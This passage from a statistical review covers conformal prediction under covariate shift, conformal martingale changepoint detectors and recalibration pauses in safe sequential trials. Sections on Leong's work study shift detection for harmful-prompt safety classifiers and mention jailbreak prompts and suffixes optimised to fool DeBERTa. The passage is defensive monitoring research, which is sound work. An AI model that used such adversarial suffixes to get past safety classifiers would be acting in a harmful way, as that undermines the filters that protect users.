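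On the wing-section data, weights estimated by logistic regression and by a random forest, a more flexible classifier, both gave an average coverage of 91.0%. Logistic regression had an advantage here because the artificial shift had exactly the form it assumes. The random forest sometimes gave a case a probability of 1 of being new, which makes the weight infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues kept its probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99. The random forest's intervals also varied more in length, and some were much longer. When there was no shift, weighting by logistic regression changed almost nothing, while the random forest made coverage slightly less steady. Estimating unnecessary weights therefore does little harm if the classifier is simple.

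The finite-sample guarantee no longer holds when estimates replace the true ratio. Among ten patients from Hospital B, the expected number of old patients is seven, but there is a 15% chance of five or fewer. If exactly five are old, the hospital will calibrate for an even mix. A threshold that misses for 2% of the young and 18% of the old will then appear to miss for 10% of patients, but the true rate is 13.2%. In a sensitivity analysis, Avery and colleagues likewise found that the coverage gap grew as the weights became less accurate. When they expect a shift, their algorithm observes the new population for a set number of steps before computing the weights. Their safety theorem assumes correct weights throughout, which they take to mean that the learner detects any later change immediately and recalculates the weights.

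Avery and colleagues use the same formula for a different mismatch, in which the past patients did not all receive the treatment the baseline policy would have chosen. They weight each record by the probability of its treatment under the baseline policy, divided by its probability under the policy that produced the data. In their tests with such records, on the chemical simulator and the film ratings, the violations that the learner counted again stayed below α.

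### What weights cannot repair

Weighting can only use the patients that the calibration set contains, so it fails for a wholly new kind of patient, such as one with a new disease strain. In Avery and colleagues' changepoint test, the old and new covariates do not overlap. Every calibration case has a true weight of zero and all the weight falls on the present case, so the correct bound is infinite. An estimator that keeps the weights within fixed limits will still produce a finite bound, but the past scores contain no information about the new region.

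Thin overlap causes similar trouble. Suppose a kind of patient makes up 1% of Hospital A's patients and 20% of Hospital B's. Each such patient gets a weight of 20, so a finite bound for one of them at ε = 0.01 requires about 1,980 calibration cases from Hospital A. A calibration set of 200 would contain about two such patients.

Weights on the covariates also cannot correct a change in how patients respond. Wang and Qiao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift*, allow one such change when the outcomes are classes. The class probabilities may differ between the two populations as long as they rank patients in the same order. If smokers are more likely than non-smokers to have a disease in one population, they must also be more likely to have it in the other. The method adds labelled cases from the new population to the calibration set. In the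 blood-pressure trial, these would be patients at Hospital B who received standard care.

### When the classifier is too good

Overlap can also seem to vanish because there are too many covariates. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tried reweighting on four models that flag harmful prompts to a chatbot. Two were small, with 86 million parameters (DeBERTa and Text-Moderation), and two were large (Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma). The covariates were the models' embeddings, lists of 768 to 4,096 numbers that represent a text. After a detector raised an alarm, Leong used logistic regression to compare 300 calibration prompts with the new ones. Leong kept the weights between 0.1 and 10 and aimed for 90% coverage.

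For every model except DeBERTa, the regression separated the calibration prompts from the new ones perfectly. It gave each calibration prompt a probability of almost zero of being new, so all the weights ended up at the floor of 0.1 and, being equal, corrected nothing. The effective sample size was 300 out of 300, which is normally a good sign. But the formula gives its maximum both when nothing has changed and when the estimator has failed completely, so a hospital that monitored only this number would miss the failure.

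Coverage after the shift rose by at most 10 percentage points for these three models, and part of that rise was an artifact of the code. Leong fixed the weight of the present case at 1, compared with 0.1 for each calibration case, which moved the threshold from the 90.3rd to the 93rd percentile of the scores regardless of the new prompts. DeBERTa's coverage rose more on paraphrased harmful prompts, from 0.395 to 0.785. But on prompts with a suffix optimised to fool DeBERTa, almost 93% of the weights were at their minimum and coverage rose by only 0.02.

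The weights stopped collapsing when Leong compressed the embeddings to 32 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Leong measured the effect on coverage for one shift, a sudden arrival of real jailbreak prompts from public collections. Coverage rose from 0.555 to 0.885 for Llama Guard and from 0.690 to 0.895 for ShieldGemma. However, 0.690 is ShieldGemma's coverage without any weights. By Leong's other figures, the collapsed weights had already raised it to about 0.765, so compression added only about 0.13. For Llama Guard, the effective sample size fell from 300 to about 20, so the recovered coverage depended on very few prompts. The weights collapsed again for ShieldGemma at 64 dimensions and for both models at 128.

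A control experiment suggests that overfitting is one cause. Leong randomly split prompts from a single source into groups of 300 and 200, so the groups differed only by chance. On Text-Moderation's 768 numbers, the regression sorted its training data with 94% accuracy but did no better than chance on prompts it had not seen, and 30% of the weights fell to the minimum allowed value. DeBERTa passed the same control. Leong did not run it on the two large models. A hospital can also check for overfitting by testing its classifier on records held out of training.

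The collapse is better evidence about covariate shift than the coverage figures are. All the calibration prompts were harmless and all the prompts after the shift were harmful, so the mix of labels changed as well. Reweighting harmless prompts cannot show how the model scores harmful ones. Leong lists other departures from the method of Tibshirani and colleagues: the limits on the weights, the fixed weight for the present case and the missing correction for sample size. When the quantile should have been infinite, the code used the largest score. Leong did not measure how often the prediction sets contained both labels, and a set with both labels always contains the correct one. The equivalent for a baseline bound would be a margin so high that the bound always holds but no new treatment can pass.

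The designers don't need compression if they know what has changed. Tibshirani and colleagues show that when a shift starts in one variable and the others change only because they depend on it, the full likelihood ratio equals the ratio for that variable. If Hospital B differs from Hospital A only in its age mix, the trial can use hundreds of covariates for prediction and still weight by age alone. Hospital B would then only have to share its percentage of old patients.

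### Matching averages and leaving some cases out

*KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) uses kernel mean matching, which finds weights directly, without a classifier, to make the calibration set resemble the new cases. The method minimises the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the largest difference between the two groups' averages over a family of smooth functions of the covariates. No weight may exceed a cap B, and the weights must average about 1.

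Capping the weights raises the effective sample size but makes the weighted calibration set match present inputs less closely. In the age example, a cap above 3.5 changes nothing. With a cap of 2 and an average weight of exactly 1, the old get a weight of 2 and the young 0.75. The effective sample size then rises from 78 to 160, but the old carry 40% of the total weight when they should carry 70%.

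Both errors appear in the theorem of Laghuvarapu and colleagues. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration outcomes,

coverage error ≤ C × MMD + 2κ + (5 + √(½ ln(1/δ))) / √(effective sample size)

C and κ depend on how well smooth functions can describe the way scores vary with the covariates. The formula shows what to minimise, but it is far too loose to certify a trial. With an effective sample size of 78 and δ = 0.05, the last term alone is about 0.70. Reducing it to 0.01 would require an effective sample size of roughly 387,000.

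When some new cases have no counterpart in the calibration set, the method can leave them out. It gives each new case a selection value between 0 and 1 and chooses these values together with the weights, subject to keeping a minimum share of the cases. Most values end up near 0 or 1. The method drops the cases with low values and recomputes the weights for the rest. The coverage claim applies only to the cases it kept.

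Laghuvarapu and colleagues tested this on five collections of molecules. The test molecules were the 15% farthest from the centre of each collection, which made them unlike the calibration molecules. The selective version kept half of the test molecules. The table gives the average difference between actual and promised coverage, for promised levels between 50% and 90%.

| Property to predict (dataset) | No weights | Logistic regression | Kernel mean matching | Selective version |
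|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity (AMES) | 0.166 | 0.102 | 0.078 | 0.065 |
| Toxicity (Tox21) | 0.409 | 0.073 | 0.053 | 0.015 |
| Entry into the brain (BBB-Martins) | 0.424 | 0.396 | 0.319 | 0.213 |
| Heart toxicity (hERG) | 0.034 | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.009 |
| Activity against HIV (HIV) | 0.185 | 0.297 | 0.087 | 0.013 |

On the HIV data, weights from logistic regression were worse than no weights. Kernel mean matching improved on the unweighted method in every case, though its error was still 0.319 in the hardest one. The paper's headline 55% reduction in error, compared with an earlier density-based method, is for the selective version, which drops the half of the molecules that are hardest to match. On all the molecules, kernel mean matching's average error was about 19% lower than the density-based method's, so most of the gain came from dropping molecules.

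Leaving cases out suits a trial with a baseline policy, because the excluded patients can have standard care. But if those patients at Hospital B are mostly old, the trial will provide little information about the drug in the people who now make up most of its intake. The method also selects from a batch of new cases, whereas the trial requires a decision about each patient on arrival. Finally, the method omits the present case's own weight at plus infinity, so the bound is always finite, even for the old patients whose bound should be infinite with 200 records, and the guarantee that depends on the infinite value no longer holds. None of the tests used a target above 90%, and the baseline bound requires 99%.

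### Updating the ratio at every step

A single set of weights fits only one new population, so the ratio has to be updated if the inputs keep changing. *CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) updates it after every case without using any outcomes. The system removes false statements from a language model's answers and aims for at most 10% of answers to still contain one. As in the trial, it gets no feedback on whether it met its aim.

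CoFact assumes that the logarithm of the ratio is a linear function of the features of a prompt and its answer. It keeps a pool of estimators, which the paper calls experts, with lifetimes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on steps. When its lifetime ends, an expert restarts from the current combined estimate. Short-lived experts can adapt to a sudden change, while long-lived ones are steadier when little is changing. At each step, CoFact averages the experts' parameters, giving more influence to those that have recently better distinguished new inputs from calibration inputs. It then calculates the weighted quantile, including the present case's own weight, and updates every expert with the new input.

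Hu and colleagues' theorem bounds the gap between the average error rate over T steps and its target. It assumes that the true ratio has the log-linear form and never exceeds a fixed value. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound has one term that shrinks as 1/√n with the number of calibration cases n, and another that depends on how fast the inputs change. If v is the average change in the input distribution per step, the second term is the larger of v^(2/3) and 1/√T. However, the proof supports only a weaker bound, with v^(1/3) in place of v^(2/3), because its final step relies on a lemma with the weaker rate. In the age example with steady drift, v is 0.01 by the paper's measure, so the stated rate would give about 0.05 and the proved one about 0.22, before any constants. Under either rate, the gap is guaranteed to vanish over a long run only if the changes become rarer or smaller.

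Hu and colleagues simulated four patterns of change over 2,000 steps: a steady slide, a smooth wave, regular jumps and random jumps. On medical questions, between 81% and 83% of answers were free of false statements with unweighted conformal prediction, compared with between 89% and 90% with CoFact. But CoFact also removed more useful content, keeping about 71% of all statements while the unweighted method kept 91%. On short biographies, about 88% of answers were free of false statements with the unweighted method and nearly 90% with CoFact.

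Comparisons with a fixed ratio make it less clear that tracking the changes was responsible. Hu and colleagues also ran the method of Tibshirani and colleagues with a single ratio, estimated in advance from all the test inputs. On the biographies it did as well as CoFact for three of the four patterns, but on the medical questions it reached only about 85%. CoFact also reached a higher percentage when the medical inputs shifted once and then stayed the same, which left nothing to track. In that case CoFact reached 90% and kept 71% of statements, while the fixed ratio reached 86% and kept 86% of statements. Some of CoFact's advantage on these data must therefore come from something other than tracking, perhaps a more cautious estimate of the ratio.

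The only test with changes that were not simulated used 1,450 real chatbot prompts in chronological order, with the first half used for calibration. CoFact was below its target for the first 50 steps and came close to it only after about step 150. A trial with 100 patients would be over by then. The theorem gives no guarantee for this period. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it covers the average over the whole run and may not hold for shorter stretches.

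## Detecting a changepoint in the inputs

A trial doesn't have to update its weights at every step if its algorithm can detect changes in the inputs. Avery and colleagues' algorithm recalculates the weights whenever it detects a changepoint, but they do not name a detector, and their safety theorem assumes immediate detection. Their test hardly needs a detector, because the old and new covariates do not overlap, so the first new case is enough to reveal the change.

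Most changes are harder to spot. At Hospital B, 70% of the patients are old, compared with 20% at Hospital A, so one old patient is only weak evidence for Hospital B. Any detector needs several patients to tell the hospitals apart, and the baseline bound is wrong until it does.

### False alarms against delay

The false alarm probability is the chance that a detector raises an alarm during the trial when nothing has changed. When monitoring has no fixed end, statisticians often instead use the average run length, which is the average number of steps before the first false alarm. The detection delay is the number of steps between a change and the alarm it triggers.

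To see how these quantities are related, suppose the trial uses a crude detector that raises an alarm after a certain number of old patients in a row.

| Old patients in a row | Average run length at Hospital A | Chance of a false alarm in 100 patients | Average delay at Hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 155 | 47% | 6 |
| 4 | 780 | 12% | 11 |
| 5 | 3,905 | 2% | 17 |

Fewer false alarms mean a longer delay. A better detector improves the terms of this exchange but cannot avoid it.

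An ordinary significance test does not solve the problem, because the chance of a false alarm grows each time the trial repeats the test. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* demonstrates this with a confidence bound designed to fail 10% of the time. The bound's failure rate stayed within 10% when the simulation checked it once, but quickly exceeded 10% when the simulation recalculated it with each new observation. Dividing the 10% among all the checks keeps the overall failure rate within 10% but makes the test much weaker.

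### Betting that something has changed

A conformal test martingale allows a check after every patient. It is the wealth of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets, patient by patient, that the data are not exchangeable.

The detector first gives each patient a score that is higher for the kind of patient it is meant to detect, here 1 for old patients and 0 for young ones. It then computes a p-value for the new patient, which is the share of all patients so far, including the new one, with a higher score, plus a random fraction of the share with the same score. Suppose there are 200 calibration patients, 40 of them old. If the next patient is old, the p-value falls at random between 0 and 0.20. If the next patient is young, it falls at random between 0.20 and 1.

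As long as the patients are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The gambler bets against this. One bet in *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues, 2017) multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.5 if the p-value is below 0.5, and by 0.5 otherwise. When nothing has changed, the two outcomes are equally likely and the average multiplier is 1, so the bet is fair.

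Say the next five patients are old, young with a p-value of 0.62, old, old, and young with a p-value of 0.31. The wealth goes from 1 to 1.5, then 0.75, 1.13, 1.69 and 2.53. A wealth of 2.53 is weak evidence of a change. Twelve wins in a row would take the wealth from 1 to above 100.

The alarm sounds when the wealth reaches a threshold c. By Ville's inequality, if the data are exchangeable, the chance of this ever happening is at most 1/c. No stopping rule can make a fair game profitable on average, so a gambler who stops on reaching c has an expected final wealth of at most 1. That expectation is also at least c times the probability of reaching c, so the probability is at most 1/c. A threshold of 100 therefore keeps the false alarm probability at 1% or less, however long the trial lasts and however often anyone checks the wealth.

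At Hospital B, the gambler always wins this bet when the patient is old and wins it three times in eight when the patient is young, which makes 81% of the time overall. The gambler's wealth then typically grows by about 22% per patient, so it takes about 23 patients to go from 1 to 100.

A gambler who knew both age mixes could do better by multiplying the wealth by 3.5 for each old patient and by 0.375 for each young one. These are the likelihood ratio weights, and the bet is fair at Hospital A because 0.2 × 3.5 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 1. The wealth would reach 100 after about 8 patients. But designers seldom know what the new population will look like, and a bet on older patients loses money if the new ones are younger.

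In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) hedge against this by dividing the wealth equally among three accounts. One bets on low p-values, one on high p-values, and one does not bet. At each step they pool 1% of the money and share it equally among the accounts, so that no account is empty when its kind of change arrives.

### Wealth lost before the change

A fair bet keeps the gambler's average wealth at 1 only because of rare lucky streaks. In the simple bet, one win and one loss multiply the wealth by 1.5 × 0.5, or 0.75, so after 50 patients at Hospital A it is typically below 0.001. If the trial then moves to Hospital B, the wealth takes about 59 patients to reach 100, and only 50 remain.

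The three-account strategy loses money more slowly. In Vovk and colleagues' simulations, its wealth halves about every 175 steps while nothing changes. After 1,000 such steps, about 2% of the starting wealth remains.

Two older procedures solve this problem by forgetting past losses. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, measures how much the wealth has grown since its lowest point:

CUSUM at step n = the largest value of Mₙ / Mᵢ over all earlier steps i

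where Mₙ is the wealth after n steps. In effect, the gambler gets a new unit to bet with whenever the wealth falls below 1. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds the ratios up instead of taking the largest:

Shiryaev–Roberts at step n = M ₙ/M₀ + Mₙ/M₁ + … + Mₙ/Mₙ₋₁

This sum is the combined wealth of many gamblers, one of whom joins at each step with 1 unit. After n steps the gamblers have brought in n units, and since the bets are fair, their expected total is also n. An alarm requires a total of at least c, so the average run length is at least c. CUSUM uses the largest ratio, which cannot exceed the sum, so with the same threshold it never raises an alarm earlier and its average run length is at least as long.

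A bound on the average run length is a weaker guarantee than Ville's inequality. In 100,000 simulations with no change, Vovk and colleagues set the Shiryaev–Roberts threshold at one million. The average time to a false alarm was about 1.1 million steps, but a quarter of the alarms came before step 320,000. In a trial of 100 patients, a threshold of 100 guarantees almost nothing. The expected total never exceeds 100 during such a trial, so this argument requires a threshold of 10,000 to keep the probability of a false alarm to 1%.

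With that threshold and the simple bet, CUSUM takes roughly 45 patients to detect the move to Hospital B, whenever it happens. The original martingale with a threshold of 100 is faster if the move comes before about patient 30 and slower if it comes later. Vovk and colleagues recommend using the original martingale for the early period and CUSUM or Shiryaev–Roberts for the rest.

A rule that raises the alarm after five old patients in a row would have done so after about 17 patients, with a false alarm probability of about 2%. It works well because its designer knew Hospital A's age mix and made the rule for this change. The martingale's guarantee doesn't require knowledge of the age mix or a rule made for a particular change. Classical CUSUM, which dates from 1954, achieves its optimal delay only if the distributions before and after the change are known. Volkhonskiy and colleagues compared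 it with their conformal version on simulated normal data whose mean shifted, and found that the conformal version's delays were not significantly worse, although it was not given either distribution.

### When the new data become normal

The wealth eventually stops growing after a change, because each p-value compares the new patient with all earlier ones, and this group gradually fills with patients from Hospital B. After 100 of them have joined the 200 calibration patients, 37% of the group is old. After about 490 have joined, the simple bet starts to lose money on average. With only 40 calibration patients, this happens after about 100.

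Vovk and colleagues saw the same effect in a test on wine ratings, in which a model trained on white wines then rated red ones. In one of three runs that used the absolute size of the model's errors, the wealth stopped growing after roughly 900 red wines, by which point red wines were no longer unusual.

A strong change raises the alarm long before this point, but a weak one may never raise it. Steady drift is harder still to detect because the comparison group drifts along with the new cases. Comparing each patient only with a fixed calibration set would prevent this problem, but the p-values would all depend on the same calibration patients. They would no longer be independent, and Ville's inequality would not apply without a further assumption.

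The comparison group has to include the calibration patients at the start. If the trial ran at Hospital B from its first day and compared its patients only with one another, they would all look alike and nothing would seem to have changed.

### Inputs, errors or losses

The delay also depends on which number the detector computes for each case. Vovk and colleagues measured this in 1,000 simulations with the wine data. The table gives the median number of red wines before the plain martingale reached 100.

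| Prediction model | Using the signed error | Using the absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 55 | 88 |
| Random forest | 70 | 222 |
| Nearest neighbour | 92 | 192 |
| Support vector regression | 156 | 720 |

The fastest detector needed 29, and it ignored the ratings and used only each wine's distance from the nearest training example. Distance is also the only one of these measures that the blood-pressure trial can compute for every patient, because computing an error requires the baseline outcome, which the trial doesn't observe for everyone.

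The disadvantage is that a detector based on inputs also reacts to harmless changes, which a martingale based on errors would ignore.

Risk tracking looks only for shifts that harm the model's performance. The method in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* starts with an upper confidence bound on the model's average loss before deployment. After each new outcome, it computes a lower confidence bound on the average loss since deployment, which remains valid under continuous checking. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. The distribution of new cases may drift in any way, provided the cases are independent.

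In a test on handwritten-digit images with several kinds of distortion, the method tolerated a 10-percentage-point increase in the error rate. Only horizontal or vertical shifts of the digits consistently raised the alarm, although people would find this distortion the least troublesome.

Risk tracking addresses the question the trial's designers care about, but it needs outcomes, and it would need a great many for a baseline bound. If the miss rate rises from 1% to 3.5%, the expected number of misses in 50 patients on standard care rises from 0.5 to 1.75, a difference too small to detect with any confidence.

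### Two martingales side by side

In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) try to detect changes quickly without unnecessary alarms. They run one martingale on the inputs alone, using the distance to the nearest neighbour. When the martingale's wealth passes a threshold, the system starts training a classifier to estimate likelihood ratio weights, which it updates with every new case. Passing this threshold does not raise an alarm.

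A second martingale uses the prediction errors. Its p-values start as unweighted shares of the cases and become shares of the total weight once reweighting begins. Suppose 10 old and 4 young calibration patients have larger errors than an old patient at Hospital B. That patient's p-value is about 0.07 without weights. With weights of 3.5 for the old and 0.375 for the young, it is between 0.18 and 0.20, so the error looks less unusual.

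If the weights are right and outcomes still depend on the covariates in the same way as before, the weighted p-values are again spread evenly and the gambler cannot expect to profit. An alarm from this martingale therefore means reweighting has failed. Prinster and colleagues combine the two results as follows.

| Martingale on inputs | Weighted martingale on errors | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Detects a change | Stays low | Mild covariate shift, which the weights correct |
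| Detects a change | Raises an alarm | Covariate shift too extreme to correct |
| Stays low | Raises an alarm | Concept shift |

They tested the system on a US survey of medical expenditure, using 3,000 new cases and changing the mix of people after the first 500. The intervals were meant to cover 90% of outcomes. Without weights, coverage rose after the change, so the shift was harmless. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm anyway. The weighted version narrowed its intervals, kept coverage at the target and raised no alarm. These results are averages over 200 runs.

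For concept shift, they compared the martingales' detection delays with those of risk tracking. Both methods had a false alarm probability of 1%, and the change came after 100 cases. On the medical data, the martingales took about 115 steps to detect the change, compared with 475 for risk tracking with ordinary intervals and 537 with weighted ones. Part of the difference arises because the martingales used the rank of every error, while risk tracking recorded only whether each interval missed. Risk tracking also averaged over every case since deployment, including those before the change.

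The advantage nearly disappears when both methods are designed to forget the quiet period. With an average run length of 20,000, the Shiryaev–Roberts version took 102 steps to detect the change and the corresponding version of risk tracking took 111. On bicycle-hire data, both took about 155. The martingales still ran much faster, taking under a second on the medical data, compared with over 80 seconds for risk tracking.

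The diagnoses are less certain than the table suggests. If Hospital B's patients are older and more often have an unrecorded kidney disease, both martingales will react, and the system will report an extreme covariate shift even though part of the problem is a concept shift. The inputs martingale may also stay low because it has not had time to grow. In one of Prinster and colleagues' tests, a classifier too simple for the shift set off an alarm that a more flexible one avoided, so a poor estimator can cause an alarm.

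In the blood-pressure trial, only the martingale on inputs could run at every step. The martingale on errors would have to wait for patients on standard care, and they are not a fair sample as long as the learner decides who gets standard care. So the investigators would know when to start reweighting but would have little evidence of whether it had worked.

### A correction to the theory

The first four versions of the WATCH paper claimed that weighted p-values are independent for any data if the weights are exactly right. Prinster and colleagues later found this to be false after using an AI model, Claude Opus 5, to review the theory. In their counterexample, which has three yes-or-no observations, each p-value on its own is spread evenly between 0 and 1, but a low second p-value makes a low third one more likely. A gambler who bets on the third only when the second is below one half gains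 8.3% per bet on average. Because the gambler's wealth can be expected to grow even when nothing is wrong, Ville's inequality no longer limits false alarms.

The corrected theorem adds an assumption called bag sufficiency: the next case may depend on the collection of past cases, but not on their order. Independent patients satisfy this assumption, so the correction does not affect the experiments. A trial would violate it if, for example, doctors recruited healthier patients whenever the most recent patient had done badly.

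A condition that matters more in practice is that the calibration set must be large enough to represent the true distribution of errors exactly. Prinster and colleagues assume this to restore the guarantee, because WATCH saves computation by no longer adding cases to the calibration set once reweighting begins, which makes the later p-values all depend on the same calibration cases. An alarm may therefore also mean that the calibration set was unrepresentative by chance.

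### Monitoring a model's outputs

Monitoring a model's outputs is a compromise between monitoring its inputs and monitoring its errors. In the trial, the outputs would be the predicted results of standard care, which the model can compute for every patient. Monitoring them would avoid alarms caused by changes in covariates that the model doesn't use, such as postcodes, but it would also miss a concept shift, which leaves the predictions unchanged.

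Leong monitored outputs in this way for the four models that flag harmful prompts. The detector compares the latest 100 or 200 outputs with a fixed reference sample from the start of the stream. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest difference, across all values, between the shares of the two samples that lie below that value. The detector has no theoretical limit on false alarms, so Leong ran it on 50 streams without a change, recorded the highest value of the statistic in each, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of these values.

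Each of the 800 test streams had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source. Leong counted a detection only if the detector raised an alarm after the change and raised none in a matching stream without a change. By this standard, it succeeded in 694 streams, or 86.8%. In all the others, it raised an alarm too early or raised one in the matching stream as well, so the failures were false alarms rather than missed changes.

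The average detection delay was 39.7 steps with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200. It ranged from about 24 steps for DeBERTa on real jailbreak prompts to 94 for Llama Guard on prompts in Singlish. These changes were large, since all of the old prompts were harmless and most of the new ones were harmful. A move between hospitals would probably be harder to detect. With a window of 100, the detector also raises no alarms in its first 200 steps, so a trial with 100 patients would end before it could raise one.

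The threshold is reliable only for streams like those used to set it. When Leong gave DeBERTa a mixture of harmless prompts from five sources, including computer code and creative writing, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the threshold on the mixed prompts lowered the rate to 2.6%. A hospital that set its threshold on one clinic's patients could expect more false alarms when it recruited from several clinics.

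A sliding window is also poor at detecting weak changes that persist, because it discards old evidence as fast as it collects new evidence. Leong simulated streams in which a constant share of the outputs came from a shifted distribution. The window needed a share of 20% to detect the shift in at least 80% of streams, and it took 365 steps. CUSUM reached that detection rate at a share of 4%, though it took 931 steps. At a share of 12%, CUSUM took 88 steps, while the window took 1,421 and detected the shift in only 55% of streams.

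CUSUM's false alarm rate in this simulation was slightly lower than the window's, so its advantage did not come from raising alarms more readily. But the simulation used only 20 streams for each share, and both detectors started exactly when the shift did. Leong's results for CUSUM on mixed harmless prompts also conflict with each other. In one run it raised a false alarm in every stream, and in another its false alarm rate rose only from 6.1% to 6.6%.

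Gradual changes take longer to detect. When Leong phased in the new prompts over 50 steps, the window took 94 steps to raise an alarm. When the change was spread over 200 steps, the window took 210 steps and missed the change in one stream in ten.

The same happens in the age example if recruitment moves steadily from Hospital A's mix to Hospital B's over 100 patients. The simple bet loses money on average until about patient 42, when about 41% of new patients are old. CUSUM with a threshold of 10,000 would typically raise the alarm around patient 115, after the trial had ended.

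### What a delay costs

After the move to Hospital B, the miss rate in the age example is 12.5 percentage points higher than promised. If the detector takes 40 steps, close to Leong's average, the expected number of extra failed bounds is

40 × 0.125 = 5

assuming that all 40 patients get new treatments. None of the five is visible to the learner.

If the move comes after patient 50 of 100, ignoring it would lead to about 6.25 extra failures. An alarm 40 patients after the move can prevent at most 1.25 of them, even if the trial corrects the bound at once. The five-in-a-row rule, with its delay of 17 patients, could prevent about four.

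The designers could instead try to allow for the delay in the error budget. A gap of 12.5 points that lasts for 40 patients averages 0.05 over 100 patients. At Avery and colleagues' settings, the budget allows an average gap of only about 0.033, so it could cover a delay of at most 26 patients.

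## Pausing to recalibrate after a changepoint

After an alarm, the investigators know that their patients have changed, but they do not yet have weights for the new patients. Algorithm 3 of Avery and colleagues pauses the search for better treatments until they have those weights.

### From the alarm to new weights

Until an alarm, Algorithm 3 works like the version for a fixed population, except that it checks for a changepoint at every step. After an alarm, the learner observes patients from the new population for T₀ steps, which the designers choose before the trial. It then compares their covariates with those in the calibration set, recomputes the weight of every calibration patient and resumes the search.

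Recalibration changes only the weights, leaving the calibration scores, the prediction model and the tally of excess violations as they were. The algorithm updates the tally only when it chooses the next treatment. After another changepoint, the learner again compares the newest patients with the original calibration set, so errors in one set of weights do not carry over to the next.

The Gaussian process that models the constraint also keeps its past values, including those from patients treated between the change and the alarm. If the bound was too low for these patients, their treatments looked safer than they were. The learner could recompute the values with the new weights and correct its tally with little computation, but Algorithm 3 does not include this step.

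As written, the algorithm does not count the observation steps among the T steps of the run, so a trial with T = 100 and one pause of 50 patients recruits 150. If the designers instead count the paused patients among the 100, the violation limit protects the other 50 less. At the experiments' settings, the learner can count up to nine violations in 100 steps. With 50 patients on standard care, all nine could fall on the other 50, a rate of 18%.

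### What patients receive during the pause

A pause is the series of steps between an alarm and the next treatment the learner chooses. Avery and colleagues describe the data from these steps as unlabelled, meaning covariates without outcomes. They do not specify how doctors should treat patients during the pause.

The trial could stop completely and enrol nobody. This would prevent harm from new treatments but produce no data on the new population, so the weights would not improve during the pause. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that taking any agent offline cuts off its future interaction, whereas running a policy already known to be safe supplies data for calibrating new ones.

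Alternatively, the learner could only record covariates while doctors treated patients as they saw fit. The covariates are enough to estimate weights, but this approach adds scores only for patients who get the baseline treatment and whose results are recorded.

The most useful option is to give every patient standard care. This cannot break the constraint, because q equals the tolerance ω. Each patient's outcome is also the baseline outcome, so each adds a score from the new population. Because everyone gets standard care, these patients are a fair sample, unlike those the learner assigns to standard care when the alternatives look risky.

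Pausing is safe only relative to standard care. Standard care might work badly in the new population, and the pause would then expose every patient to it while the learner recorded no violations.

After the pause, the learner could also move away from standard care gradually, using the method in *Conformal Policy Control*. This method uses outcomes from the safe policy to limit how much more likely the new policy can be than the safe one to choose any given action. It assumes that the environment stays the same, so those outcomes would have to come from the pause, not from before the change.

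### What the safety argument assumes

Avery and colleagues state in a corollary that Algorithm 3 satisfies the safety constraint under weighted exchangeability. They argue that their main theorem also covers the algorithm with pauses, because the pauses are for finding better weights and the theorem already assumes correct weights.

This argument does not depend on the detector or on T₀. The corollary would also apply to an algorithm that observed only one patient, or never paused, as long as its weights were correct. It therefore assumes correct weights, which detection and reweighting are supposed to produce.

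An argument that depended on the pause would have to assume that the learner detects the change at once, that the new weights are correct, that the old and new inputs overlap, and that the relation between inputs and outcomes has not changed.

A statistical detector can't realistically flag a changepoint immediately. The five-in-a-row rule takes about 17 patients to detect the move to Hospital B, and the martingales that Prinster and colleagues tested took more than 100 steps on average, which is longer than a 100-patient trial.

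But some changes, such as a trial's planned move to another hospital, need no detector because their dates are known in advance. Li (2026), in *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration*, studied such changes in power markets and at a central bank, including Australia's switch to settling electricity trades every five minutes. A 90% prediction interval fixed before the switch covered the price on only 51.5% of the next 400 days. A forecaster who recalibrates from an announced date avoids the detection delay but still has to wait for new data.

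Whether the weights are correct depends on how many covariates matter. If only age matters, a short pause is enough. Among 50 patients at Hospital B, the observed share of old patients has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, and an error of that size would typically shift a 10% miss rate by less than one percentage point. With hundreds of covariates, the classifier that estimates the weights can fail completely.

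Algorithm 3 has no check for such a failure, but a pause on standard care makes one possible. The learner can compute the reweighted bound for each paused patient and count a miss if the outcome exceeded it. If the true miss rate were 5% instead of the promised 1%, the chance of seeing no misses among 50 patients would be only 8%. If it were 2%, the chance would be 36%, so the check detects large errors but often fails to detect small ones. It can detect failures from any cause, including poor overlap and a changed relation between inputs and outcomes.

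### A test in which the old cases could not help

In Avery and colleagues' changepoint experiment, the covariates jump from the range 0 to 1 to the range 4 to 5, so the two ranges don't overlap. They varied the time of the changepoint and plotted the violation rate, using ten random seeds for each result. With what they call correct reweighting, the rate stayed below the limit α of 0.1, though it was slightly higher when the change came early. When the learner did not adjust for the change, early changes raised the violation rate most because more of the run came after them.

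The way the data were generated may explain why ignoring the change did so much damage. Each outcome is the sum of a random function, with a standard deviation of about 1, and five times a context variable. If the change is in that variable, outcomes rise by about 20 under both standard care and new treatments. A prediction model trained on the variable's old range might not predict this rise. The bound would then be about 20 too low, and nearly every new treatment would pass, including many worse than standard care.

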